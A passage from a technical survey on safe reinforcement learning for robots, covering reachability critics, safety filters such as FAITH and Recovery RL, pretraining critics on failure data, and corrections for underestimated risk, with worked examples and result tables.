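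Capping the margin also helps. If the designer treats every distance above 1 m as 1 m, the true safe set stays the same, because it depends only on the sign of the worst margin. The average margin before the failure is then at most 1 m, and in the 20-step example a discount of about 0.94 is enough to get the sign right. But the critic no longer distinguishes between states that are more than a meter clear of danger.

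*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes discounting that makes the Bellman operator a contraction by changing what the value means. It proposes a discounted operator for a related problem, and in its numerical experiments the boundary between positive and negative values matches the exact solution's.

### Requiring the robot to arrive somewhere

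Hsu and colleagues found a version in which discounting errs towards caution. In a reach-avoid problem, the robot has to reach a target without failing on the way. Let $\ell(s)$ be a second signed margin, positive inside the target. Their update, with signs changed to match the safety margin, is

$$V(s) = (1-g)\min\{m(s),\ell(s)\} + g\,\min\Big\{m(s),\;\max\big\{\ell(s),\,\max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

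The robot gets no credit for surviving if the episode ends before it reaches its goal. Hsu and colleagues prove that for every discount factor below 1, the states with a positive value are a subset of those from which the robot can succeed. The subset grows towards the full set as the discount factor rises.

A designer can use this for safety alone by choosing a target where the robot can rest indefinitely. For the car, the target could be standing still in front of the wall. With a low discount, the filter would then brake too early, whereas with the plain safety equation it might brake too late. The designer must know such a resting state, and a plane in flight has none nearby.

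The proof covers the exact solution, but neural networks regularly violated the guarantee because their errors outweighed the caution built into the equation. Hsu and colleagues measured how often a network predicted success in states where its own policy failed. For a simulated car with three state variables, this false-success rate was 6.6% or 7.9%, depending on how sharply the car could turn. It rose to 20% for a lunar lander with six state variables and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars, which they tested from 11.4 million starting states.

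They therefore suggest using the network only to choose actions. Before accepting a state, the program simulates the learned policy from that state and checks whether it succeeds. An accurate simulator rules out false successes, and the rate of false failures for the simulated car was 4.8% or 2.5%. However, this method requires a dynamics model, which a learned critic was supposed to avoid.

Hsu and colleagues compared their reach-avoid policy, which was trained on margins, with policies trained on ordinary summed costs. On a course with two thin obstacles, policies trained with a collision penalty drove into the obstacles in the central region, while the reach-avoid policy gave the right outcome almost everywhere. The researchers suspect that the abrupt change in cost at an obstacle's edge was hard to pass back to earlier states. On an easier course, the cost-trained policy avoided failure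 when the penalty was large enough, but it often passed close to the obstacles.

### One policy for reward and margin

A policy that always maximizes the worst margin will keep the car parked. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the safest action is only necessary at the edge of the safe set, and that a robot well inside it can pursue its task. They train a critic for the task policy's own worst margin, which satisfies

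$$V_m^\pi(s) = \min\{m(s),\, V_m^\pi(s')\},$$

and use the same kind of discount as Fisac and colleagues during training. The policy then maximizes reward subject to $V_m^\pi(s)\ge 0$ in every starting state from which safety is possible.

To enforce so many constraints, another network learns a weight $\lambda(s)$ for each state. The policy maximizes the average of $Q(s,a)+\lambda(s)Q_m(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the ordinary reward critic. The weight rises wherever the predicted margin is negative. In a state where violation is unavoidable, it keeps rising until it reaches a cap, so the policy there mainly limits the violation, and reward has little effect on its actions.

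Yu and colleagues first tested the method on a double integrator, a point mass with limited acceleration. The learned safe set closely matched the grid solution. They then had a simulated quadrotor follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitude band of 0.5 to 1.5 m. The trained policy stayed inside the band and followed the circle closely where it could. A policy constrained by a hand-designed barrier function also avoided violations, but it only moved horizontally. However, the new method explored the edge of the safe set and caused more violations early in training. Yu and colleagues describe it as a method for safety after convergence, which limits its use on a robot that has to learn without breaking.

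In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object that the worst margin is a weak training signal once a violation is unavoidable. If a robot will later intrude 1 m into a forbidden zone, avoiding a 0.5 m intrusion beforehand does not change the value. The objective therefore does not penalize smaller violations, however many there are, and does not guarantee that the robot will return to the safe set.

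In doomed states they minimize the discounted sum of violations instead. They prove that, for deterministic systems and a discount close enough to 1, the best policy under their objective returns to the safe set whenever possible, and does so with the smallest discounted sum of violations. The right objective for a task depends on the damage that violations cause. A robot arm near a person's head should probably minimize its deepest intrusion, while a vehicle that has left its lane should get back into it.

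### FAITH

Yu and colleagues ask one policy to serve two purposes, and the two can call for opposite changes to the same network. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict in *FAITH* by giving safety its own networks. The method trains the critic for the safest possible future and the backup actor $\mu$ described in the previous section, then adds a filter and a task policy. With the sign converted, the critic's target is

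$$y = (1-g)\,m(s) + g\,\min\{m(s),\, Q_m(s',\mu(s'))\}.$$

In some training episodes, the backup actor also takes control of the robot, so that the buffer contains the actions that the critic's targets depend on.

The filter is a network that receives the state and the proposed action and adds a correction. Its training loss is

$$\|a_{\text{exec}}-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\{0,\;\delta - Q_m(s,a_{\text{exec}})\}.$$

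The first term keeps the executed action close to the proposal. The second penalizes a predicted margin below a small buffer $\delta$, and its weight $\lambda$ increases during training. If no action has a predicted margin of at least $\delta$, the loss favors the action with the best predicted margin, so the method needs no separate fallback action. The predicted margin of an exact minimizer would be within $d^2/\lambda$ of the best, where $d$ is the largest distance between two possible actions.

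The task policy learns from reward alone and, as in Recovery RL, treats the filter as part of its environment, so it can learn to plan around the filter's corrections. A perfect filter keeps the robot in the safe set and changes only actions that would take it outside. Zhang and colleagues show that with such a filter, the best return under this scheme equals the best return of any safe policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation of task policy and filter for two competing quadruped robots.

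Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a double integrator in which reward and safety conflicted. The point mass had to stay within a distance of 1 from the origin, but its reward was highest at a distance of 2. About 350 of the 4,096 test episodes began in doomed states. FAITH kept all the others safe, with a return of −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the analytical optimum. From the doomed starts, its average overshoot matched the optimum of 0.150. The results of Yu and colleagues' method varied widely between training runs on this task, although it had learned an accurate safe set on their own double integrator. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from adjusting the policy and the penalty weight at the same time.

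The result depended on several training choices. Cutting the maximum penalty weight to a quarter left only 0.01% of episodes safe. When the backup actor's episodes in the buffer were replaced with more from the filtered task policy, the share of safe episodes fell to 84% on average and varied greatly between runs. In a simulated car task from Safety Gym, FAITH was safe in every test episode. Replacing the filter with a search over 1,025 random actions reduced the share of safe episodes to 96.9% and made the controller 18 times slower.

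The largest experiment used a simulated humanoid with 29 motorized joints. The margin was the clearance between the robot's body and a protected region representing a person. Falling over did not count as a failure. In one task the robot followed walking commands, and in the other it also received a push at the start. The comparison filter used a barrier function on a simplified model of the robot, with a gain that sets how quickly the robot may approach the region.

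| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier function, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier function, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier function, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return. It had about ten more safe episodes out of 4,096 than the barrier function with a gain of 1, at almost the same return. In the push task, it beat the best barrier function by 0.9 percentage points, a gap that chance could explain, and its return was much lower because the robot let itself fall to get away from the region. In the episodes where every controller failed, the deepest intrusion averaged 0.153 m for FAITH and 0.165 m for the best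 barrier function. The spread between episodes was more than ten times this difference for both controllers. FAITH roughly matched the well-tuned barrier functions without needing a supplied model of the robot, but these figures don't establish that it is safer.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, with boxes in place of a person. The robot regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. They collected no safety statistics on the hardware. They call the condition the filter enforces "a learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate", because the discount and the network's errors can each give a doomed state a positive margin. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives formal bounds from such errors for a double integrator, a much smaller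 system.

### When only labels exist

Many designers have no signed distance. A camera may show that a glass has broken, for example, but not how close it came to breaking. The designer can still set the margin to +1 in safe states and −1 in failed ones and use the discounted equation. A doomed state $n$ steps from failure then has the value

$$V = (1-g^n)\cdot 1 - g^n = 1-2g^n.$$

The safety Q-function for the safest possible policy gives the same state a score of $g^n$. The reachability critic is therefore now the ordinary critic on a different scale, with its threshold of zero corresponding to a risk score of 0.5. It detects unavoidable failures up to 68 steps ahead at a discount of 0.99, but only up to six at 0.9. Neither the near miss at the wall nor the severity of a crash provides any information to the critic any longer.

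With deterministic dynamics, a designer can drop the discount and predict only whether failure is avoidable. The binary Bellman operator passes the label back unchanged:

$$B(s,a) = \max\Big\{c(s),\; \min_{a'} B(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Here $B$ is 1 if failure must follow, however far away it is, and 0 if the robot can avoid it. The update isn't a contraction, and for a parked car both 0 and 1 satisfy it. One solution assigns 1 to every state and action, so a filter using it would veto everything.

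The other solutions can also be too strict, but none is too lenient. If an exact solution scores an action 0, the next state has not failed and has another action that scores 0, so the robot can keep choosing such actions forever without failing. But a solution may reject a safe region if the robot cannot reach any accepted state from it. To prevent this, the designer can add examples known to be safe, such as a robot standing still on level ground, and train the critic as a classifier to fit both the examples and the equation. A network satisfies the equation only approximately, so it can still accept a doomed state.

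### When the outcome is random

When the dynamics are random, the same action can lead to different worst margins, and a critic trained on sampled steps learns their average. Suppose an action leads to a worst margin of +3 m with probability 0.9 and −2 m with probability 0.1. The average is $0.9\times 3-0.1\times 2=2.5$ m, so a filter with a threshold of zero passes the action even though it fails one time in ten. A positive score therefore no longer means that an action is safe. An action that always leads to a worst margin of 2.5 m gets the same score, so the designer cannot recover the probability of failure from the score.

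Ganai and colleagues therefore replace the margin with the probability of ever violating the constraint, which satisfies the same undiscounted equation as Geibel and Wysotzki's risk. The score is again easy to interpret, but it no longer reflects how close the robot came to failure. They weight reward by one minus the safest policy's probability of violation and the discounted sum of violations by that probability, so the severity of violations still influences the policy. They report high returns with few or no violations in several sets of simulated robot tasks.

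Another option is to keep the margin but assume the worst disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust form of the problem in which an opponent chooses the disturbance that makes the margin as small as possible. A positive value then means that the robot is safe against all allowed disturbances. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that methods which account for such disturbances have to learn an additional model or a disturbance policy. The designer must also set a limit on the disturbance. For a walking robot, allowing every conceivable push would leave the safe set empty, but if the limit covers only ordinary pushes, the calculation omits rare hard ones.

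*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires the agent to reach a target, but it returns to estimating probabilities. Its Bellman equation is a contraction, and the exact solution is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target without failing, so it can underrate a safe plan. Hsu and colleagues' discounting is similarly conservative for deterministic systems.

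## Collecting failure data and pretraining the critic

Unless someone can measure the distance to failure, a critic has to learn from recorded failures, and these become scarcer as the robot improves. A robot that falls once in 100 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts to record 100 falls. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that the agent needs many examples of unsafe behavior to learn what to avoid, but every example it produces itself is a failure that the critic was meant to prevent. Designers can avoid this problem by collecting failures in settings where they do little damage and training the critic on them before the agent starts its real task, which is called pretraining.

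### Where failures can come from

Failure data is easiest to collect in simulation, where a robot can fall a million times using only computing time and the program can label every fall exactly. But simulated floors and motors differ from real ones, so a critic trained in simulation may misjudge where danger begins. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained a simulated quadruped while varying its foot friction and the masses of its body and legs. They suggest this as a way to transfer to real robots, but they ran all their experiments in simulation. Zhang and colleagues ran their humanoid controller on a physical robot but gave no count of its failures there.

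Collecting failure data on the real machine at low speed avoids the errors of a simulator and makes collisions less severe, since halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. However, the recordings then contain no fast motion, and the critic will later have to be accurate at high speed.

A human supervisor can also stop the robot just before a crash, but such recordings need careful labeling. If the program treats the stop as a harmless end to the episode, the critic learns that driving at a wall is safe. The designer can label the stop as a failure, but the critic then learns to predict when the supervisor would intervene, including when there is no need. The program can instead treat the recording as cut off and use the critic's own estimate for the last state. This avoids teaching the critic that driving at a wall is safe, but it must learn that crashes are failures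 from other data.

A designer can also stage failures by steering the robot into an object that can withstand the collision. This produces many real failures per hour, but only of the kinds the designer has thought of.

Logs from other tasks may already contain failures. Luo and colleagues consider accident logs from a robot's earlier deployments. The logs don't need to include demonstrations of the new task, because the critic learns from single steps. Besides accidents, they must also contain harmless steps. If a company keeps only its crash recordings, every approach to a junction in its data ends in a crash, and a critic trained on that data will greatly overestimate the risk of junctions.

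### Pretraining on a safer task

Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, has a pretraining phase on a safer task and a fine-tuning phase on the target task. Both tasks have the same states, actions and failure label, but their reward, dynamics and starting states may differ.

The critic is a neural network with adjustable weights $\psi$. Training fits it to the safety Bellman equation by minimizing

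$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q_\psi(s,a) - c(s) - (1-c(s))\,g\,\bar Q(s',a')\Big)^2\right],$$

where $\bar Q$ is the slowly updated copy of the critic, known as the target network. If the critic itself supplied the target, every update would also shift the value it was aiming for. Suppose the robot is still standing, the target network scores the next step at 0.5, and the safety discount is 0.7. The target is then 0.35, and a critic that currently outputs 0.2 moves up towards it.

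Pretraining repeats three steps:

1. The task policy acts without a filter for a set number of steps. The program stores these steps in a large buffer and uses them to improve the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the policy for varied actions as well as for the task.
2. The filtered policy runs for several whole episodes, which the program stores in a small buffer.
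3. The program updates the critic on the small buffer.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that the small buffer of recent episodes gave better estimates of the failure probability. They had intended to draw the next action $a'$ from the filtered policy as well, but their implementation draws it from the unfiltered one. Early in training the critic rated most actions as dangerous, so its filter rejected many that were safe and would have increased the reward.

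During pretraining, the filter also selects actions whose scores lie just below the threshold where possible. With a threshold of 0.1 and candidates scored at 0.02, 0.09 and 0.3, it would choose the one at 0.09. If the robot then falls more often than the score predicts, the critic learns that its boundary between safe and unsafe actions is too permissive. An action scored at 0.02 would provide less information about this boundary. The method deliberately takes more risk than necessary, which makes sense only while failures do little harm.

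The designer also chooses the threshold and the safety discount in this phase, because testing values on the target task would be unsafe. The defaults were a threshold of 0.1 and a discount of 0.7. With these values, the filter can react to an unavoidable fall at most six steps ahead.

During fine-tuning, the policy starts from its pretrained weights and every action passes through the filter. The policy's objective also includes a penalty for predicted risk. The published procedure updates the policy but not the critic. When no candidate passed the threshold, taking the least risky action usually stabilized the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

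Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated domains:

| Domain | Failure | Change from pretraining to target task | Result during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with noisy movements | Falling into one of two lava pits beside a narrow bridge | None described | About 1% falls |
| Quadruped | Falling over | Target speed raised from 0.3 to 0.4 m/s | About 5% falls, against roughly three times as many for SAC |
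| Hand with five fingers turning a cube | Dropping the cube | Turn increased from 90 to 135 degrees | Fewest drops of all methods, but a lower reward than SAC |

The SAC agent had the same pretraining and fine-tuning but no safety critic, so the difference in falls is due to the critic and its filter rather than the policy's pretraining. On the quadruped, SQRL also learned more steadily because fewer episodes ended early from falls. With the cube, the filter was sometimes too cautious, which reduced both drops and reward.

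These failure rates leave out the falls during pretraining, which lasted 500,000 steps for the quadruped and a million for the hand. Leaving them out is fair for a robot that can pretrain in simulation, but if pretraining happens on hardware, the designer has to add those falls to the total.

### Staging violations in advance

Recovery RL stages violations instead of having the agent practise on a safer task. For navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the Object Extraction task, a simulated gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any blocks. A simple controller guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements once it was close, which made toppling likely.

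Each dataset contained between 6,000 and 20,000 steps. In Object Extraction, 363 of 20,000 steps were violations, or 1.8%. A maze task with camera images had the highest share, with 3,466 violations in 20,000 steps. Pretraining the critic took 10,000 updates on this data, and its training continued while the agent learned the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered in Object Extraction. Performance was much worse without pretraining of the critic and the recovery policy. It fell much less when they kept the pretraining but stopped all later updates to these two networks. On this task, then, the staged data already contained most of what the critic had to learn. But that data came from the same blocks and gripper as the final task, so the result doesn't show that a frozen critic would work in a new environment.

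The agent also performed well with 1,000 staged steps instead of 20,000, but clearly worse with fewer than 1,000. If violations made up the same share of the smaller set, about 18 were enough. This is encouraging for anyone who has to stage failures by hand, but the blocks can topple in only a few ways. A walking robot can fall in many more ways, and 18 examples would probably miss most of them.

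The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot. Using camera images, the agent had to bring the tip of an instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The staged data contained 6,000 steps, 649 of them with violations. On the robot, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. In simulation, it was between two and 20 times as high. Each method had ten training runs in simulation but only three on the robot. Every method with a safety critic had the same staged data, so Recovery RL's lead over those methods comes from how it used the critic's score.

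The remaining violations show where more data might help. In Object Extraction, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of them, so the critic had predicted the danger, though perhaps too late for the recovery policy to prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control in any of them, so the critic had failed to predict the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck there, even though violations were six times as frequent in the robot's staged data as in Object Extraction's.

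One recommendation is to stage violations in many different ways, because runs that head straight for an obstacle give the critic little data on glancing contact or on how late the robot can still turn away. A designer can add runs that swerve at the last moment, so that the training data includes both safe and unsafe actions from the same positions.

### When failures are rare in the buffer

Even a good set of failures can be diluted or deleted once the agent starts collecting its own data. Recovery RL updates the critic on batches of 1,000 steps. A batch drawn at random from the 20,000 staged steps of Object Extraction contains about 18 violations. After the agent adds 80,000 safe steps, a batch contains fewer than four. If the buffer fills up and overwrites its oldest steps, it deletes the staged failures first. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping old unsafe steps in a large buffer.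 A designer can also store the failures separately and draw a fixed number for each batch.

Drawing failures more often has a side effect when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to a fall with probability $p$, and the program draws the steps that end in a fall $w$ times as often as the others. The critic then learns the probability

$$\hat p = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

For $p=0.02$ and $w=50$, the estimate is 0.51 instead of 0.02. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would then veto an action that is safe 98% of the time. Multiplying the loss on each oversampled failure step by $1/w$ corrects the estimate. The failures still appear in more batches, but they keep their correct weight in the average loss.

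Another way is to draw more steps from dangerous situations, such as those the current critic scores as risky, regardless of what happened next. This does not distort the estimate for any given action, because safe outcomes are as likely to enter the batch as failures. Favoring the last 20 steps before every fall can distort it, because this leaves out the occasions when the robot did the same thing and stayed upright. If an action in a given state always has the same result, neither method distorts the estimate.

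No sampling method can supply a kind of failure that is missing from the data. If none of the recordings contain a fall on ice, the designer has to stage or simulate one.

### Training on the action that was executed

A filter creates another source of error because the robot may not carry out the action that the policy proposed. Suppose a policy has proposed a lunge near the edge of a platform 100 times. Early in training, the filter allowed five lunges, and three of them ended in a fall. It replaced the other 95 with a step back, and none of those led to a fall. A critic trained on executed actions estimates the risk of a lunge as 3/5, or 0.6, while a critic trained on proposed actions estimates it as 3/100, or 0.03. With a threshold of 0.1, the second estimate would lead the filter to allow lunges again. After enough new falls, the estimated risk would rise above the threshold and the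 filter would go back to blocking them.

The value of 0.03 correctly measures how often the robot falls after proposing a lunge while the old filter is running. But the filter needs the probability of a fall if the lunge is executed, and only executed lunges provide evidence about that.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument for the critic that predicts reward. The recorded next state results from the executed action, so pairing that state with a different action proposed by the policy generally breaks the Bellman equation. Their program stores both actions and trains the reward critic on the executed one. To compute the target, it samples the next action from the policy, passes it through the filter, and scores the result. The argument follows from the equation, and they don't report an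 experiment that trains the critic on proposed actions instead.

For reward, however, training on proposals, as Recovery RL does, is a consistent alternative. When Thananjeyan and colleagues instead trained the task policy on executed actions, the agent rarely succeeded in Object Extraction. Kushwaha and Biron face a related problem, because their policy update uses the reward critic to score unfiltered proposals, including some that the robot has never executed. They add a penalty that pushes proposals towards actions the filter would allow. A safety critic cannot be trained on proposals instead of executed actions, because it has to score each proposal before the filter changes it.

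The buffer should store the executed action, which is the command that reached the motors. If a motor controller limits a command of 1.4 to 1.0, the buffer should contain 1.0. If a human operator overrides the robot, the buffer should contain the operator's command rather than the policy's.

### What old data is worth in a new task

Each stored step consists of a state, an action, a next state and a failure label. Whether a critic can be reused depends on which of these are still correct.

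| What changes | What is still correct | What needs replacing |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | The whole step | The next action in the Bellman target, if the critic evaluates the task policy |
| The dynamics | The label of each recorded state | The next state |
| The meaning of failure | State, action and next state | The label |

If only the reward changes, the old failure data is still fully useful, but the critic's scores may be wrong. Suppose the pretrained policy always slowed down after a fast step, so the critic gives a fast step a risk of 0.05. A new reward for speed leads the policy to keep going fast, and the true risk rises to 0.2. Retraining the critic on the old steps, with next actions from the new policy, can correct the score without any new falls. A critic that estimates risk under the safest possible policy doesn't need this correction.

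Retraining can't fill gaps in the data, however. A robot that runs faster may reach leg speeds that never occurred in pretraining, and the critic then has to extrapolate. SQRL's results on the quadruped suggest that a critic can handle a target speed one third higher. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the handling of states and actions outside the training data to future work.

### Adapting to new dynamics

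If the robot carries a heavy load, a stride that used to end in a firm stance may end in a stumble. The old recording still contains the firm stance, and neither new labels nor new next actions will correct it. SQRL also worked when the quadruped's foot friction rose by 25% after pretraining, but this is a mild change compared with losing a motor.

MESA (Meta-learning for Safe Adaptation) prepares a critic for larger changes between environments. It assumes that the same states count as failures in every environment, but that the actions leading to them may differ. For example, a robot has fallen when its head touches the floor, whether or not all its joints work.

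The method starts with recordings from several environments with different dynamics. Let $L_i(\psi)$ be the critic's loss on the data from environment $i$. One update on these data would change the weights to

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha\nabla L_i(\psi),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Ordinary training on all the data would look for weights that make the sum of the losses $L_i(\psi)$ small. Meta-learning instead minimizes the sum of $L_i(\psi_i')$, the losses after the update. The resulting critic may be inaccurate in every environment at first, but a little data from any one of them improves it quickly.

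The program then adapts this critic to a small dataset from the new environment, trains a recovery policy on the same data, and continues as in Recovery RL. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the gaps in the walls move. The meta-learned critic matched the new gaps after fewer updates than a critic trained on all the mazes together.

The experiments with MESA covered five simulated domains, with five training runs each. In one domain, a running robot called HalfCheetah had lost power in one joint. The training data covered four such failures, with an average of about 400,000 steps for each, and the new environment had a different one. MESA reduced violations by up to half while the agent learned its task. It had a clear advantage over joint training for HalfCheetah and for a four-legged robot with a similar fault. The gap was small in two navigation tasks, perhaps because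 the safe actions were nearly the same in all environments. On a pole-balancing task, MESA did about as well as the other methods.

The critic also transferred to a kind of fault missing from its training data. Luo and colleagues trained it only on complete failures, then tested it on HalfCheetah with some joints at 50% to 95% of normal power. MESA again had fewer violations than joint training and performed the task better.

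The adaptation itself needs failures, though. For HalfCheetah, the dataset from the new environment had 40,000 steps from a random policy, with about 2,400 violations. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of these steps was enough, while an eighth gave clearly worse results. At the same rate, a quarter would contain about 600 violations. These are harmless in simulation, but a damaged physical robot couldn't safely hit its head on the floor that often. The reported reduction in violations, of up to half, covers only those after this dataset was collected. The navigation tasks needed far less data, with 15 violations in about 100 steps for one and 36 in about 200 for the other.

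### When the meaning of failure changes

A robot that only had to stay upright may later have to avoid touching people too. Its old recordings still show what each action led to. If they also include the positions of nearby people, a program can compute new labels and retrain the critic without running the robot again. Changing the old critic's threshold would not help, because its score contains no information about touch.

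Removing a failure from the list is harder. If kneeling used to count as a fall, the old episodes end when the robot kneels. They don't show whether it can get up, so the designer needs new recordings that start from a kneeling position.

Sometimes people can't write down the new rule but can tell whether a whole recording was acceptable. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns a score for every step from a single label per recording. Its network estimates the probability $P_t$ that the recording is still safe after step $t$. The step's score is the factor by which this probability changes, $P_t/P_{t-1}$. If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.94 and then to 0.30, the two factors are 0.99 and 0.32, so the last step accounts for most of the drop. Multiplying the factors for all steps gives the probability for the whole recording, which training compares with the label. The network keeps every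 factor between 0 and 1, so a later step can't make up for an unsafe one.

The logarithms of these factors serve as step costs for an ordinary algorithm that trains a cost critic. Low and Kumar first trained the scoring network on existing recordings until its accuracy was about 95%. As the policy changed, they kept retraining the network on a mix of new and old recordings so that it didn't forget what it had learned.

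In twelve simulated tasks, a recording counted as unsafe if it contained more than 25 violating steps. The agent had access to neither the rule defining a violation nor the limit, but its average cost stayed below 25 in every task. Its returns were often somewhat lower than those of an agent that had access to both. On a four-legged robot, for example, its return was 2,885, compared with 3,313 for the other agent.

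The method needs many labels; in eight of the tasks, Low and Kumar used about 2,700 to 5,800 labeled recordings per task. A script labeled the recordings by applying the hidden rule, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when human judges make mistakes. The method also attributed most of the failure to the few steps just after the count of violations passed 25, although the earlier violations contributed just as much.

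## Making the critic err towards caution

Even a critic trained on plenty of failure data will predict the wrong risk for some actions. Training favors actions with a low predicted risk, and a prediction can be low either because the action is safe or because the critic is wrong. The errors that affect what the robot does are therefore mostly underestimates, so a slightly lower threshold may not be enough protection.

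### How random errors become underestimates

Suppose five actions each have a true risk of 0.2, and the critic's score for each is off by 0.1 in a random direction. On average, the scores are correct. But the lowest of the five scores is 0.1 unless all five errors happen to be upward, which occurs once in 32 cases, so the lowest score averages about 0.106. A program that always picks the lowest score ends up with a risk of 0.2 and a prediction of about half that. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the general rule. For errors $\epsilon$ that average zero,

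$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_C(s',a')+\epsilon_{a'}\big)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a').$$

This applies directly to a critic for the safest possible policy, because its Bellman target contains a minimum. Other algorithms have no explicit minimum, but when costs exceed the limit, their policy updates move towards actions with lower predicted cost, which has a similar effect in smaller steps. Optimizing for reward makes the problem worse. If a robot has ten dangerous shortcuts and the critic wrongly scores one as safe, the policy will learn to take that one.

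The Bellman equation then passes the error back to earlier steps. Suppose a fall is certain 20 steps ahead and the safety discount is 0.99, so the correct score is 0.82. If every target along the way uses a next-step score that is 0.01 too low, the learned score is 0.64.

If the agent has never tried an action, the recorded steps can't correct the critic's score for it. Most of those steps are labelled 0, so the network may well give an unfamiliar action a low score too. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that filters built on learned world models can confidently misclassify risky situations as safe when they are unlike the training data. The agent will eventually correct such an error by trying the action, but it may fall when it does.

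Gao and colleagues measured the bias of the critics in two existing algorithms, constrained policy optimization and a method that adjusts the penalty on cost with a feedback controller. They compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes run under the same policy. The predictions were consistently too low in several environments. Both algorithms learn from fresh data, so old data in a replay buffer can't be the only cause.

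Off-policy algorithms have the problem too. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents an algorithm called COX-Q and measures the bias in its cost estimates on five navigation tasks where costs are rare. Early in training, its critics underestimated the cost, and the agent exceeded the cost limit. Changing how the agent explored made little difference on these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is underestimation rather than exploration.

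### The conservative penalty

The Conservative Safety Critics method (CSC) of Bharadhwaj and colleagues adds a penalty to the critic's training loss. They adapted it from conservative Q-learning, an algorithm for learning from a fixed set of recordings. That algorithm lowers the predicted reward of actions that the recordings don't support, so that the policy doesn't chase imaginary gains. For a risk score, caution means predicting too much, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of the penalty. Their critic minimizes

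$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the replay buffer, $\pi$ the current policy, $y$ the Bellman target and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty.

The squared error is the ordinary Bellman loss. The first term of the penalty uses recorded states but new actions drawn from the current policy. It has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss raises the scores of these actions. The second term lowers the scores of the actions the robot took in those states. Without it, the penalty would raise the score of every action the policy might take, including those the robot has tested thousands of times. If the policy chooses the same actions as those in the buffer, in the same proportions, the two terms cancel and only the Bellman loss remains.

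To see how far the penalty moves a score, consider a single state with a few possible actions and a critic that stores one number for each. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the current policy chooses action $a$, and $\beta(a)$ the share of $a$ in the recorded data for that state. The part of the loss that depends on $Q(a)$ is

$$\alpha\big(\beta(a)-\pi(a)\big)Q(a) + \tfrac12\,\beta(a)\big(Q(a)-y(a)\big)^2.$$

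At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $Q(a)$ is zero, so $\alpha(\beta-\pi)+\beta(Q-y)=0$. Solving for $Q$ gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

The penalty raises the scores of actions the policy now chooses more often than they appear in the data, and lowers the scores of actions it chooses less often than they appear there. The same ratio minus one appears in the condition on $\alpha$ in CSC's theorems, covered in the section on guarantees.

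### What happens to a single action

Suppose a robot can trot or walk, and both have a Bellman target of 0.05. The policy has recently shifted towards trotting, but the buffer contains mostly walking. The scores below use a penalty weight of 0.1.

| | Trotting | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the current policy | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the recorded data | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bellman target | 0.05 | 0.05 |
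| Change due to the penalty | +0.100 | −0.043 |
| Score | 0.150 | 0.007 |

Averaged over the current policy's choices, the score is $0.6\times0.150+0.4\times0.007$, or about 0.093, which overstates the risk, as intended. This average never falls below the correct one, because the excess is $\alpha\left(\sum_a \pi(a)^2/\beta(a) - 1\right)$, which is zero if the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. But the score for walking alone is too low, at only a seventh of its target.

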